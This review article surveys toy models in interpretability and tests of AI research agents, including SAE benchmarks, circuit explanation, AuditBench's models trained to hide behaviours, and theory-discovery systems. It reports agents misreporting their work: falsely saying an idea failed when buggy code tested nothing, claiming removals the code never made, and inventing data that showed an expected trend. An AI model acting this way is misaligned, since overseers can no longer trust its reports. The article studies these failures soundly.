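The team also edited the model by hand, changing what a single subcomponent writes so that the model would complete any emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but a standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning did less damage to the surrounding text but more to text elsewhere. The researchers had picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them, so other edits may well be harder.

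In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". That is optimistic for a method shown on a 67-million-parameter model, and the computing power required is an obvious obstacle. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey write that decomposing a large model takes vast amounts of it. They propose recovering only the parts that handle chosen inputs, such as code in the web-styling language CSS, and leaving everything else to one large catch-all part. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) ties the parts more closely to directions in activation space and includes experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

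A deeper problem may be that transformers are not sparse enough for this kind of explanation. A commenter on the announcement doubts that they are, and the 150 subcomponents behind one pronoun support that doubt somewhat. Requiring minimality means assuming that a network uses only a few of its parts at a time. If a model uses many of its parts on every word, even a correct decomposition will be long.

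No one has a full account of how a language model works, so researchers still need toy models whose mechanisms they know. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their L⁴ network to test methods like SPD. It has the shared neurons that the compressed computation model was supposed to have, and they worked out its mechanism before applying any decomposition method to it.

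## What AI agents do with toy models that people give them

Researchers can use a toy model with a known mechanism to test both interpretability methods and the analysts who use them. Since 2023, they have used such models to test how well AI agents do interpretability research. A research agent is a language model that has access to tools and plans experiments, runs them and interprets the results over many steps.

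An early test was FIND (function interpretation and description), which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented in December 2023. According to MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, it is a collection of synthetic functions that imitate things a network might compute, such as arithmetic, operations on strings of text, or a neuron's response to certain words. Each comes with a correct description. The agent can't look inside a function, so it has to test inputs and observe the outputs. If a synthetic neuron responds to ground transportation, the agent might try "tree", "happiness" and "car", find that "car" gives the highest value, and then try planes and boats to see where the response stops.

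The agents did better than earlier automated methods but still failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. They often got the general behaviour right but missed details, such as a range of inputs where the function was noisy or irregular, probably because they sampled too little there. Their accuracy improved significantly when the researchers gave them relevant inputs to start from. FIND tests how well an agent experiments, but not whether it can analyse weights and activations.

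### Claude improves a sparse autoencoder

In early 2026, David Chanin asked an agent to improve sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark he had built with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. Its data are artificial activation vectors with 768 dimensions, each a sum of known feature directions. On average, 34 of the 16,384 features are active in a vector. The most common features are active in up to 40 per cent of vectors, and the rarest in about one in 2,000.

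About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only when its parent is, which leads to absorption. Two children of the same parent are never active together. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents for the 16,384 features, which also encourages hedging.

The main score, F1, treats each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to it. Precision is the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances that the latent catches. F1 combines the two as

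2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

so it is high only when both are high. Ordinary linear probes reached 0.974. The best SAE reached about 0.88. It was a Matryoshka SAE, in which the first few latents must reconstruct the vector by themselves, as must each of several larger groups that contain them. This pushes common, general features to the front of the dictionary.

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) describes a simple set-up in which a loop repeatedly prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to follow the instructions in a text file. In each round, Claude picked an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and wrote a report. Training one SAE took about 20 minutes on a single GPU. Chanin steered the work by editing a list of ideas in the file.

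By the next morning F1 had risen from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional input from Chanin, it reached 0.97, level with the probes. The average similarity between learned and true directions rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin later found that even a dictionary trained with perfectly correct activations only reached about 0.87 at this size, so there was little room left on that measure. Five changes produced the gains:

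| Change | What it does | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Falling number of active latents | Training starts with more active latents per input and gradually reduces them | An option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Separate training of inner groups | Each smaller group of latents learns from its own error and from the full SAE's error, but not from the groups in between | An option in Chanin's code, which Chanin hinted at |
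| LISTA encoder | The SAE corrects its first choice of latents | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
| TERM loss | Inputs with large errors count slightly more in training | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts |
| Sorting by frequency | The most frequently active latents move to the front of the dictionary during training | Chanin |

The LISTA encoder impressed Chanin most. An ordinary SAE chooses its active latents in one step, so interference can switch on a latent whose feature is absent. Classical dictionary learning deals with this by repeatedly reconstructing the input from a guess and using the error to correct the guess. Claude found *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, which uses a neural network to approximate such a procedure, and adapted the method for SAEs.

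Let z be the latents' first scores, r the part of the input that the chosen latents fail to reconstruct, and E the encoder's weight matrix. The corrected scores are

z + 0.3 E r,

and the SAE then chooses its active latents again. As an illustration, take two features whose directions have length 1 and an overlap of 0.6. Suppose that the encoder uses the same two directions, that a latent needs a score of 0.5 to be active, and that only the second feature is present, at strength 1.

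| | Latent for the absent feature | Latent for the present feature |
|---|---|---|
| First score | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Correction | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| New score | 0.42 | 0.89 |

At first both latents are active, and together they overshoot the input. The correction lowers both scores enough to switch off the wrong latent but not the right one.

Claude got the best results with a single correction, although the original method repeats the correction. When Claude used more than three corrections, or let training adjust the factor of 0.3, the SAE reconstructed the data better but matched the true features less well. *SynthSAEBench* had already documented a similar fault in Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time. When the features overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the data better but found fewer of the true features. A more flexible encoder can apparently use accidental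 overlaps to lower its error.

Only the LISTA encoder and the TERM loss came entirely from Claude, and the TERM loss made very little difference. Chanin had told Claude to look at related fields before starting. He hadn't heard of LISTA, but thinks it would have been obvious to try for someone who knew both SAEs and classical dictionary learning. A commenter says interpretability researchers were already using algorithms of this kind in 2024. Claude therefore found a suitable old method and made it work in a new setting, which is a useful research skill but different from inventing a method.

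Claude also made mistakes that a careful student would probably have caught. In one round, a bug kept the experiment from testing anything, but Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It found the error only after Chanin suggested checking whether the code was running. It also kept building on the first things that had worked and needed encouragement to try something very different.

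### Did the gains hold on language models?

Chanin couldn't show that the changes helped on language models. The LISTA encoder seemed to break on them with a factor of 0.3, and with a smaller factor any effect was hard to distinguish from noise. Testing one change properly could cost more than $1,000 in computing. Chanin thinks sorting by frequency is almost certainly an improvement, but hasn't proved that either.

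The noise comes largely from the available tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, also by Chanin, examines SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models. Two of its measures can get worse as an SAE trains, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. Chanin also trained four variants of one type of SAE three times each. Only seven of 34 measures separated the variants clearly enough to rule out chance, and four of those concerned reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three repetitions. These tests could therefore easily miss a real improvement on a language model.

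Some of the gains may well also be specific to the benchmark. Claude chose and scored its ideas on the same synthetic model, and Chanin suspects that it over-optimised for that model. One commenter, who had used AI to automate research on probes, warned that an agent can try so many ideas that some will score well by luck. The obvious remedy is to choose ideas on some synthetic models and measure the result on others, and Chanin plans to build a set of models with different properties.

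Another commenter had set Claude agents the same task two weeks earlier, and the agents reached 0.989 with a different method. It checks whether removing each active latent would harm the reconstruction, and switches off about a third of them. This score is higher than that of the probes, which Chanin had described as a ceiling. A linear probe evaluates each feature separately, while this method takes the other active latents into account, so the probes' score didn't have to be the limit. The commenter hadn't tested the method on SAEBench either.

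### Explaining circuits built from programs

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) asked agents to explain the parts of small transformers whose structure was known in advance. This task is closer to the reverse-engineering of induction heads.

Such a transformer starts as a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do. A compiler called Tracr translates the program into weights. Compiled weights look unlike those of trained networks, so the InterpBench collection uses more natural networks trained to carry out the same programs. During training, one component's activation is replaced with its activation from another input, and the network is trained so that its output changes as the compiled version's would after the same swap. Training also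 penalises any contribution from components that have no role in the program.

One of these networks outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "c, x, a", the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP in the first layer marks every "x", which gives 0, 1, 0, and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks up to each position. The agent receives example inputs and outputs and is told which components matter. It has to describe what each component does and what the whole network computes.

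Khan and colleagues annotated 84 such networks, with 163 components in total, to make a benchmark called AgenticInterpBench. They left out two networks for a well-studied language task because an agent might remember the published explanation. Their own agent, HyVE, handles one component at a time. It observes the component's activations, proposes a role, and tests the proposal by changing activations and checking the output. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE makes another, up to three per component. At the end, it assigns each component one of five labels, such as "aggregator".

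| Language model behind HyVE | Correct labels | Description score | Whole task correct | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 46% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 58% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 59% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 25% | 62% |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, since 72 of the 163 components are labelled "mapper" and an agent that always chose that label would score 44 per cent. The descriptions are harder to guess. Two AI judges scored them, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower score each time.

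The three stronger models nearly always proposed roles that fitted their observations, but they had more trouble testing those proposals. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its attempts to run code failed, often because of programming errors such as arrays of the wrong shape. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests more often left part of the claim unchecked. In one example, an MLP recognised spam words one at a time. The agent proposed that the MLP also combined information from earlier words, then designed a test that didn't check for this.

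An agent can answer correctly without testing anything. HyVE with Claude still identified 65 per cent of the tasks without the testing stage. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 networks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified as many tasks as HyVE did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four others, it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. A benchmark like this can measure skill in reverse-engineering only if it scores the experiments as well as the answers.

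The researchers also tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. People had worked out the roles of the circuit's ten components by experiment. Claude explained eight correctly and two partially, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partially. Gemini got only one right, although it had given the best explanations of the small networks. It often assumed that a component caused the answer because the component's activations correlated with the answer. One circuit isn't enough to rank the models, but Gemini's result shows that a high score on networks built from programs doesn't guarantee success on an ordinary language model.

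### Searching for concepts in a real model

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) gave agents a real language model to study, Gemma-2-9B-IT, with existing SAEs of 131,072 latents at two of its layers. The researchers chose 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, cats and tax filing, and the agent had to find the latent that best represented each one. It could write test texts and see which latents they activated before submitting a single latent per concept.

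There was no ground truth to score against, so the researchers compared each submission with a latent that people had selected. The first score measured how prominent the submitted latent was among all the latents on suitable texts, with 100 meaning as prominent as the human choice. The second measured how well it distinguished those texts from similar but unsuitable ones, such as an English text about Portuguese. For the third, which measured steering, the researchers added the latent's direction to the model's activations, and an AI judge rated how much more the concept appeared in the model's replies. Ten agents each tried every task three times.

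| | Overall | Prominence | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human selection | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (lowest) | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

Some of the agents' experiments were very good. While searching for a cat latent, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that responded at 33 to sentences about cats. It then tested the candidate on "Copycat killer", which gave 44, and "Catalytic converter", which gave 25. It concluded that the latent detected the letters "cat", rejected it, and found the one that people had chosen.

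In other cases, agents designed the right test but misread the result. While looking for Portuguese, the same model wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English. Its candidate latent responded at 3.8 to the Portuguese sentence and 4.5 to the English one, but the model submitted it anyway and scored 14 overall. While looking for clinical symptoms, GLM-5.2 found that its candidate responded at 70 to a medical history without any symptoms, and dismissed this as negligible. Running more tests did not make up for misreading the results. Kimi K3 got the highest overall score with an average of 39 texts per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115 and finished seventh.

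The experiment's design probably exaggerates the gap in steering that Tan and colleagues emphasise. The agents could only measure activations, so they couldn't test steering before submitting a latent, whereas some of the human choices came from a public list of latents already known to steer well. The overall score can also penalise a good choice. GPT-5.6 Sol's latent for Portuguese separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the human choice, but its activations were weak, so it got 4 out of 100 for prominence and only 64 overall. The experiments that the agents misread are better evidence of a weakness, because the agents had the relevant numbers.

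### Do interpretability tools help an agent?

An agent that investigates a language model can often just talk to it. The fairest comparison so far is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 56 versions of a language model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it. These models are much too large to be toys, but the researchers knew which behaviour they had put in each one. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and could make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

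With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most effective additional tool had another language model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, and it raised success to 58 per cent. Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from about 40 to 47 per cent on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and received the milder training against confession. These tools made little difference on models trained on example conversations, and SAEs barely helped with any type of model. Steering the target's activations to try to make it more honest reduced success to 22 per cent.

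Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool that revealed useful evidence in a separate test could still fail to help the agent. Some agents hardly used the tool, some couldn't distinguish its useful output from noise, and some had the right evidence but didn't turn it into a hypothesis. Part of the problem may therefore lie with the agents rather than the tools.

An implanted behaviour may be easier to detect from activations than one that arose in ordinary training. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers collected many such experiments and asked an agent to predict whether a change to a prompt would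 change the behaviour. The agent predicted no better with access to SAEs, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) than it did by just reading the conversation.

The agent in this study couldn't question the model or change its activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result therefore applies only to tools that read activations. The descriptions from these tools usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever described one as causing the other. Karvonen and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders produced an explicit causal statement in 0.6 per cent of the cases where the change had an effect. Barez and colleagues consider it an open problem to make such tools clearly useful to agents.

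### Checking an agent's work

Chenhao Tan, who did not work on *SAEScientist-Bench*, thinks interpretability should suit research agents unusually well. In a 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan pointed out that the experiments need only a model and computing power, and that researchers can test many claims directly by intervening on the model. Agents could already run such experiments by then, and Tan thought the bottleneck had become reviewing their work and knowing when to trust it.

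Tan's group found that agents often lacked "meta-knowledge", such as an understanding of what counts as validation. One agent was supposed to validate a circuit, but it only checked that each component was on its own list and never ran the model. Other agents said they had removed components when their code hadn't, or presented a correlation as a causal test. The explanations that Claude Code gave without doing interventions fit this account.

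Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes similar problems from several months of everyday use. When an agent couldn't download a data set, it sometimes invented data that showed the expected trend. Agents also described poor results as meaningful and treated a suspicious 100 per cent accuracy as a breakthrough. Goodfire attributes part of the difficulty to research having no equivalent of the tests programmers use to check whether software works. Toy models can partly fill this gap, because when a network's mechanism is known, researchers can catch a false explanation of it without repeating all the agent's work.

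Chenhao Tan's group is building a second agent to review the first. It checks whether the code carried out the plan, whether another agent can reproduce the result, and whether the finding applies to new cases. The last check is the hardest, since even human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise. Tan acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the reviewing agent. Researchers could start with networks whose mechanisms are known, giving the reviewer a mixture of true and false explanations and counting its mistakes.

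These tests can measure how well an agent works towards an answer or score that people have fixed, but not how well it chooses what to simplify. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso decided that their synthetic features should be straight directions arranged in trees, and they say they don't know how to set properties such as the strength of correlations to match a real model. Raising F1 provides no evidence about whether those choices were right. Similarly, an agent could solve Ising's one-dimensional model perfectly without noticing that the model has too few dimensions to explain magnets.

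A commenter on Chanin's experiment suggested having a second Claude search for settings of the synthetic data that make the new SAE fail. That agent would at least have to learn which properties of the data matter, although people would still choose which properties it could vary.

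## Whether agents can design toy models themselves

Designing a toy model involves noticing a puzzle, choosing what to leave out, building the network and its data, naming the phenomena that appear, and predicting something outside the toy model. Elhage and colleagues started from the puzzle of polysemantic neurons and left out language and depth.

The best toy models produce concepts that correctly predict something about networks that weren't used to design the model. Agents have done parts of the work of designing such models in separate projects. But as of early December 2026, there appears to be no published case of an agent starting from a puzzle about large networks and choosing its own toy model to explain it.

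### Explaining clusters in a small network

The most relevant attempt comes from Imbue, an AI company that released a research tool called Catalyst in July 2026. Imbue's *Autonomous theory discovery* (2026) describes how Catalyst's agents explained an oddity in a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 500 ReLU neurons. The network learns the function

x₁ + x₂ + |x₁| + |x₂|,

which equals 2ReLU(x₁) + 2ReLU(x₂). Its weights start out extremely small. If we plot each neuron's two input weights as a point, the points first line up along the diagonal and later split into two directions. Researchers call this a bifurcation. The Imbue team expected neurons to leave the diagonal at different speeds, because their starting weights were random, but couldn't see why they left in distinct groups.

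The agents found that the grouping depended on the size of the starting weights, the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each weight update. Most of the clusters disappeared with larger batches. The team sketched an explanation from these findings, and Catalyst made it more rigorous and tried to refute it.

A simple calculation shows how small batches could produce clusters. A ReLU neuron learns only from inputs that activate it, so training pushes neighbouring neurons the same way when they are active on the same inputs. For example, two neurons at 44 and 46 degrees lie on either side of the diagonal. The input (1, −1) activates only the first. The target for this input is 2, but neurons near the diagonal output almost nothing, so training pushes the first neuron towards the x₁ axis and leaves the second where it is. The input (1, −0.5) activates both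 neurons, and training on it pushes them in the same direction.

If the inputs point in random directions, a batch of ten has about a 5 per cent chance of containing one that separates two neurons a degree apart. Otherwise, the two neurons move together. A batch of a thousand contains five or six such inputs on average, so even neurons this close move differently.

Imbue next tested whether agents could get from a description of the clusters to the mechanism without a human sketch. Single answers from language models were unreliable, and none gave a complete explanation. Gemini 3.5 Flash was sometimes on the right track, while Claude Opus 4.8 almost never made the connection with batches on its first attempt.

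Catalyst therefore develops a population of competing theories. One agent explores the phenomenon and picks several different ideas, and other agents turn each idea into a full theory with mathematical or experimental support. In each round, the system selects theories, favouring those with high scores. It then repairs or shortens a theory, or writes a fundamentally different one. Dedicated reviewers try to refute every statement and look for gaps. Separate lines of theories never share experimental results, which makes the agents repeat some work but keeps them from all settling on the same idea.

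Five kinds of score decide which theories get more attention:

| Dimension | How Catalyst scores it |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Agents use each theory to predict up to ten past experiments without seeing the results. The score depends on accuracy and on how many experiments the theory covers |
| Soundness | An agent judges how serious the reviewers' mathematical and logical objections are |
| Completeness | An agent ranks the theories by how fully they explain the phenomenon |
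| Length | A word count of the main part, with shorter theories scoring higher |
| Adherence | An agent checks whether the theory follows the user's instructions |

Within five rounds, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all found the right mechanism, although many of their first theories were wrong. Sonnet 4.6's best theory still had some errors and gaps. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, did not find the mechanism.

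This is good work on a question that strong models could not answer in one attempt. But people had noticed the clusters, chosen the network and the target function, and decided which theories were right. The prediction score covers only experiments the agents ran while studying this phenomenon. Reviewers suggest ways to generalise a theory, but nobody tested whether the winning theory predicted anything about a larger network.

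The explanation also needed no new concept, since anyone who trains networks already knows about batches and active neurons. Imbue writes that current agents struggle to create new frameworks, formalisms or abstractions, which may limit them to insights they can reach with existing ones. It adds that users must ask specific questions, because broad ones are still unlikely to give useful results.

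### Liu's randomly chosen toys

Ziming Liu wants agents to find the puzzles as well. In *Research agents should target knowledge graphs, not papers* (February 2026), he described how he used AI for his blog on toy experiments. Coding agents wrote the training code well. They also wrote code to compute quantities that describe a network, but sometimes made mistakes in defining meaningful ones. Liu looked for interesting effects in the plots himself and did not use agents for interpretation.

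*Research agent 1*, the first post from Liu's own research software, shows what was still missing. It repeats an earlier experiment with a network that has ten inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on 500 examples to fit a sum of rapidly varying sin² functions. The agent-generated part of the post, a log of actions, defines a "nonlinear rate", apparently the share of neurons that are active on some inputs but not on others. This is a sensible measure because a ReLU neuron that is active on every input behaves linearly, and one that is never active outputs zero.

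In the first layer, an S-shaped curve fitted the nonlinear rate better than three alternatives, and the fitted rate fell from nearly 1 to about 0.13. The log ends there, with nothing about why a network would lose most of its nonlinear neurons while learning such a nonlinear function, which is the question that might lead to a concept.

Liu described the next stage in a later essay, *AI4AI needs its own "world model"*. An agent would pick a toy model at random, run experiments and report anything interesting. Liu would interpret the reports, look for regularities and suggest where to go next.

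Liu also wants many toy models because even the best researchers have seen too few experiments. Leading researchers can often predict how a training run will go, an ability he calls "vibe training". They develop it by seeing many experiments and extracting rules from them. But a person who runs three to five experiments a day is already productive, and most people stay in one subfield. A friend in computer vision once assured Liu that a certain trick always improved performance, because it had done so in every case the friend had seen. When the friend tried it on language, performance got worse.

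Toy models could provide the missing experience, as simulators do for robots. They take little compute and are easy to control, though they may be unrealistic. Liu is therefore more interested in a system that can assemble toy models from interchangeable parts than in any single well-made one. A model trained on the results would learn to predict from a toy model's set-up how its training will go.

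Language models may already be acquiring some of this ability without such a system. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments from a description of each experiment and the results of earlier ones in the same series. The newest models' error is about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows.

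However, a system could predict training curves perfectly without explaining them, and it could be as hard to understand as the networks themselves. Picking toy models at random also skips the choice of what to leave out. Elhage and colleagues kept sparsity because they had a reason to think it mattered for polysemantic neurons. A random toy model leaves things out for no reason, so its unusual behaviors may have nothing to do with large networks. Agents could find out which of these behaviors persist when the model changes, but somebody would still have to decide which of those are worth explaining, a decision Liu reserves for himself.

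### Choosing experiments

The main part of *TasteVal* measured how well a model chooses experiments once it has a problem. It used eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model described experiments in words, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. The coding agent was the same in every run. Each attempt had 40 hours on one GPU. If the best human expert needed 40 hours to reach a given score and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

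Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This suggests agents are already good at the experimental part of building and studying a toy model.

Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random start. That would be risky with toy networks, which often settle into different solutions from different starts. The strongest human experts, by contrast, first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation.

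Jaffe and Sherburn also checked the models' submissions for new ideas. They had an AI model classify 540 of them, and none contained a structural component that was missing from the literature. Neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts hadn't invented anything either, since 92 per cent of their submissions used or combined published methods essentially unchanged and the other 8 per cent modified a published method. The tasks apparently didn't call for invention, so the result is weak evidence about whether agents can invent.

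Agents seem to be better at producing experiments than at ranking them. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and got 415 proposals for small experiments. AI auditors considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new, of which 73 were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. The agents' top choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks did, but Kanke could not show that they did so more often than the first experiment each agent wrote down.

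### Theories of human choice

Psychology is the field where agents have come closest to choosing their own simplifications. There, a short program can serve as a toy model of a person. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, June 2026) introduced AutoCog, a system that studied how people choose between two products when several experts of known reliability have rated both.

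The researchers specified the task, the range of possible experiments, a theory's inputs and outputs, and two starting theories. In each cycle, an agent designed an experiment for which the two current theories predicted different results, and the system ran it online with human participants. Another agent judged the results, and a third revised or replaced the weaker theory.

When experts' ratings were 0 or 1, AutoCog arrived at a theory in which people weight each rating by the expert's reliability raised to a power. If the power is near 0, people weight all experts nearly equally. If it is 1, they weight each expert by the stated reliability, and if it is large, they follow the most reliable expert. The theory covers three older ones with a single adjustable number. Two other groups had independently found a similar model with the help of AI.

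The researchers then allowed ratings on a longer scale, and AutoCog proposed that each additional point adds less than the one before. Suppose one product has ratings of 1, 4, 2 and 2, and the other has 0, 5, 2 and 2. If the experts are equally reliable, the totals are the same, but the theory predicts a preference for the first product because going from 0 to 1 adds more than going from 4 to 5. None of the older theories compared predicts this.

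Jagadish and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and tested them on new participants. They predicted that people would favour the option with the advantage at the low end of the scale, and people chose it 58 per cent of the time, clearly more than half. They also predicted that preferences would weaken if every rating rose by the same amount. The share choosing the expected option fell only from 77.4 to 74.5 per cent, a drop that barely passed the planned test.

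The agents found and described a regularity, then used it to make a correct prediction. The idea wasn't entirely new, since diminishing sensitivity is central to prospect theory, a well-known account of how people make risky choices. The agents could find it only because people had extended the rating scale. Ratings of 0 and 1 allow only one step, so no experiment could have shown that later steps count for less. Ising's single line of magnets had a similar fault. AutoCog searched well within the space it had, but it could not detect that the space was too small.

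In *ATLAS*, Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026) built a related system whose competing theories are small, sparse neural networks, and tested it on simulated learners. There too, agents or algorithms design the experiments that distinguish between the theories, but people chose what kind of network a theory could be.

### Variations on known experiments

Agents have also changed existing set-ups. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that form and test hypotheses about AI models on topics that people give them. One topic was subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from apparently unrelated data. Earlier researchers had found that a model trained on number sequences written by a model that preferred owls came to prefer owls too.

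The agents extended this to pictures. They trained an image generator to prefer bananas, had it draw fruit, removed every banana picture, and trained a fresh copy of the original generator on the rest. When asked for its favourite fruit, the copy drew a banana 25.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.1 per cent for a copy trained on an ordinary generator's pictures. This is a toy model by Liu's broad definition, with a complex network and deliberately simple data. But the puzzle came from earlier research, and the experiment shows that the effect occurs but doesn't explain how the network produces it.

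The same agents introduced the term "belief heads" for attention heads that help a model keep track of who believes what. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, switching off one such head lowered accuracy on questions about another person's belief from 86 to 34 per cent. Agents can therefore name a mechanism and test it by intervention. However, they did this in an existing language model rather than a toy model they had designed. Research on induction heads also suggests that it takes years to find out how far such a concept holds.

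Other work from autumn 2026 also started from material that people supplied. Tan and colleagues gave agents a finished language model and finished dictionaries. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (November 2026), an agent reanalysed three earlier physics experiments, testing models from the literature and rejecting some that looked promising but made no physical sense. Claude Fable 5 proposed a broader set of models than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but rarely brought in physics that the weaker model had missed. This task is closer to model design than the one Tan and colleagues set, but selecting a published model is still easier than deciding what to leave out of a new one.

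### Cheap experiments and expensive judgement

The main reason to expect agents to succeed is that toy experiments are quick and inexpensive to run. The clustering network trains in a web browser, and Claude could train a sparse autoencoder on synthetic data in about 20 minutes. Even on the larger tasks in *TasteVal*, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including salary. If agents can't tell which of 415 proposals is best, a laboratory working with toy networks can run them all.

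The skill may also be easier to teach than it looks. Liu thinks that building toy models takes at most 10 per cent talent and 90 per cent hard work, given the right method. He quotes his doctoral supervisor, Max Tegmark, who advised replacing a thing we don't understand with simpler and simpler ones until we reach one we can start to understand. An agent could follow that advice, then move back towards the real network one change at a time, as Liu recommends. But Liu, who knows the method well, hasn't handed interpretation over to agents.

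More experiments help only if somebody can tell which results matter, and there is no agreed way to score insight. In an extreme example from Imbue, a network's complete training program, data and random seeds together predict everything the network will do, but a person learns nothing from them. Catalyst's scores for length and completeness help exclude such answers, but an AI model decides what counts as complete.

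Experts find this hard to judge too. In August 2026, Anthropic published TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, each labelled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. At first, researchers agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. The team then discussed the proposals and kept only the judgements that people were confident about. It estimates that other researchers would agree with the resulting labels 77 per cent of the time. The best model agreed with 60 per cent of the labels.

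Agents also do worse without a clear target. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks and told the model only that a score existed, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the human experts used for comparison could see their scores. But toy-model design is harder still, because it doesn't have even a hidden score to guess at.

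In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) trace the problem to machine learning in general, which they say is organised around prediction instead of reusable explanatory mechanisms. This is a reason for doubt, but not a decisive one, because AutoCog's agents were rewarded for predicting behaviour and still produced a simple theory that people could understand. That worked partly because the system had to fit many different experiments at once, which made it harder to succeed with a separate trick for each.

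Human researchers have no score for insight either. They find out whether a toy model was illuminating by using its concepts, which can take years. The storage model appeared in 2022, but the strongest test of its ideas about why adversarial attacks transfer between networks came in 2026. But people train agents mostly on tasks with quick feedback, so agents get very little practice at choosing what will prove useful later.

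Producing toy models in bulk could make this problem worse, because some will mislead people, as the compressed computation model misled experienced researchers. Somebody would have to check each one, so an agent that can design toy models will also have to be good at finding their flaws.

### How to test an agent

A natural test would be to give an agent only what people knew before 2022 and the puzzle of polysemantic neurons, and see whether it designs something like the storage model. This wouldn't work with current models, because their training data covers superposition. Pavel Panchekha makes the same point about calculus, evolution and special relativity, and proposes testing models in a scenario that doesn't depend on a discovery already in their training data.

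The other way to avoid the problem is to train a model only on old text. Simon Willison discusses a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931, and quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity by itself. A test on polysemantic neurons could use a much later cutoff, which would leave far more text to train on. But today's agents owe much of their skill to recent training, which somebody would have to reproduce while keeping out everything written about superposition after the cutoff.

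Even then, the test would be easier than it sounds, because the agent would not need to invent the idea of superposition. The superposition hypothesis dates from 2020 at the latest, and compressed sensing is much older. The agent would still need to see that the way to study superposition is to make up the features and vary how sparse they are. A different toy model would be just as good if it led to the same predictions, so the graders shouldn't just compare the agent's network with the published one.

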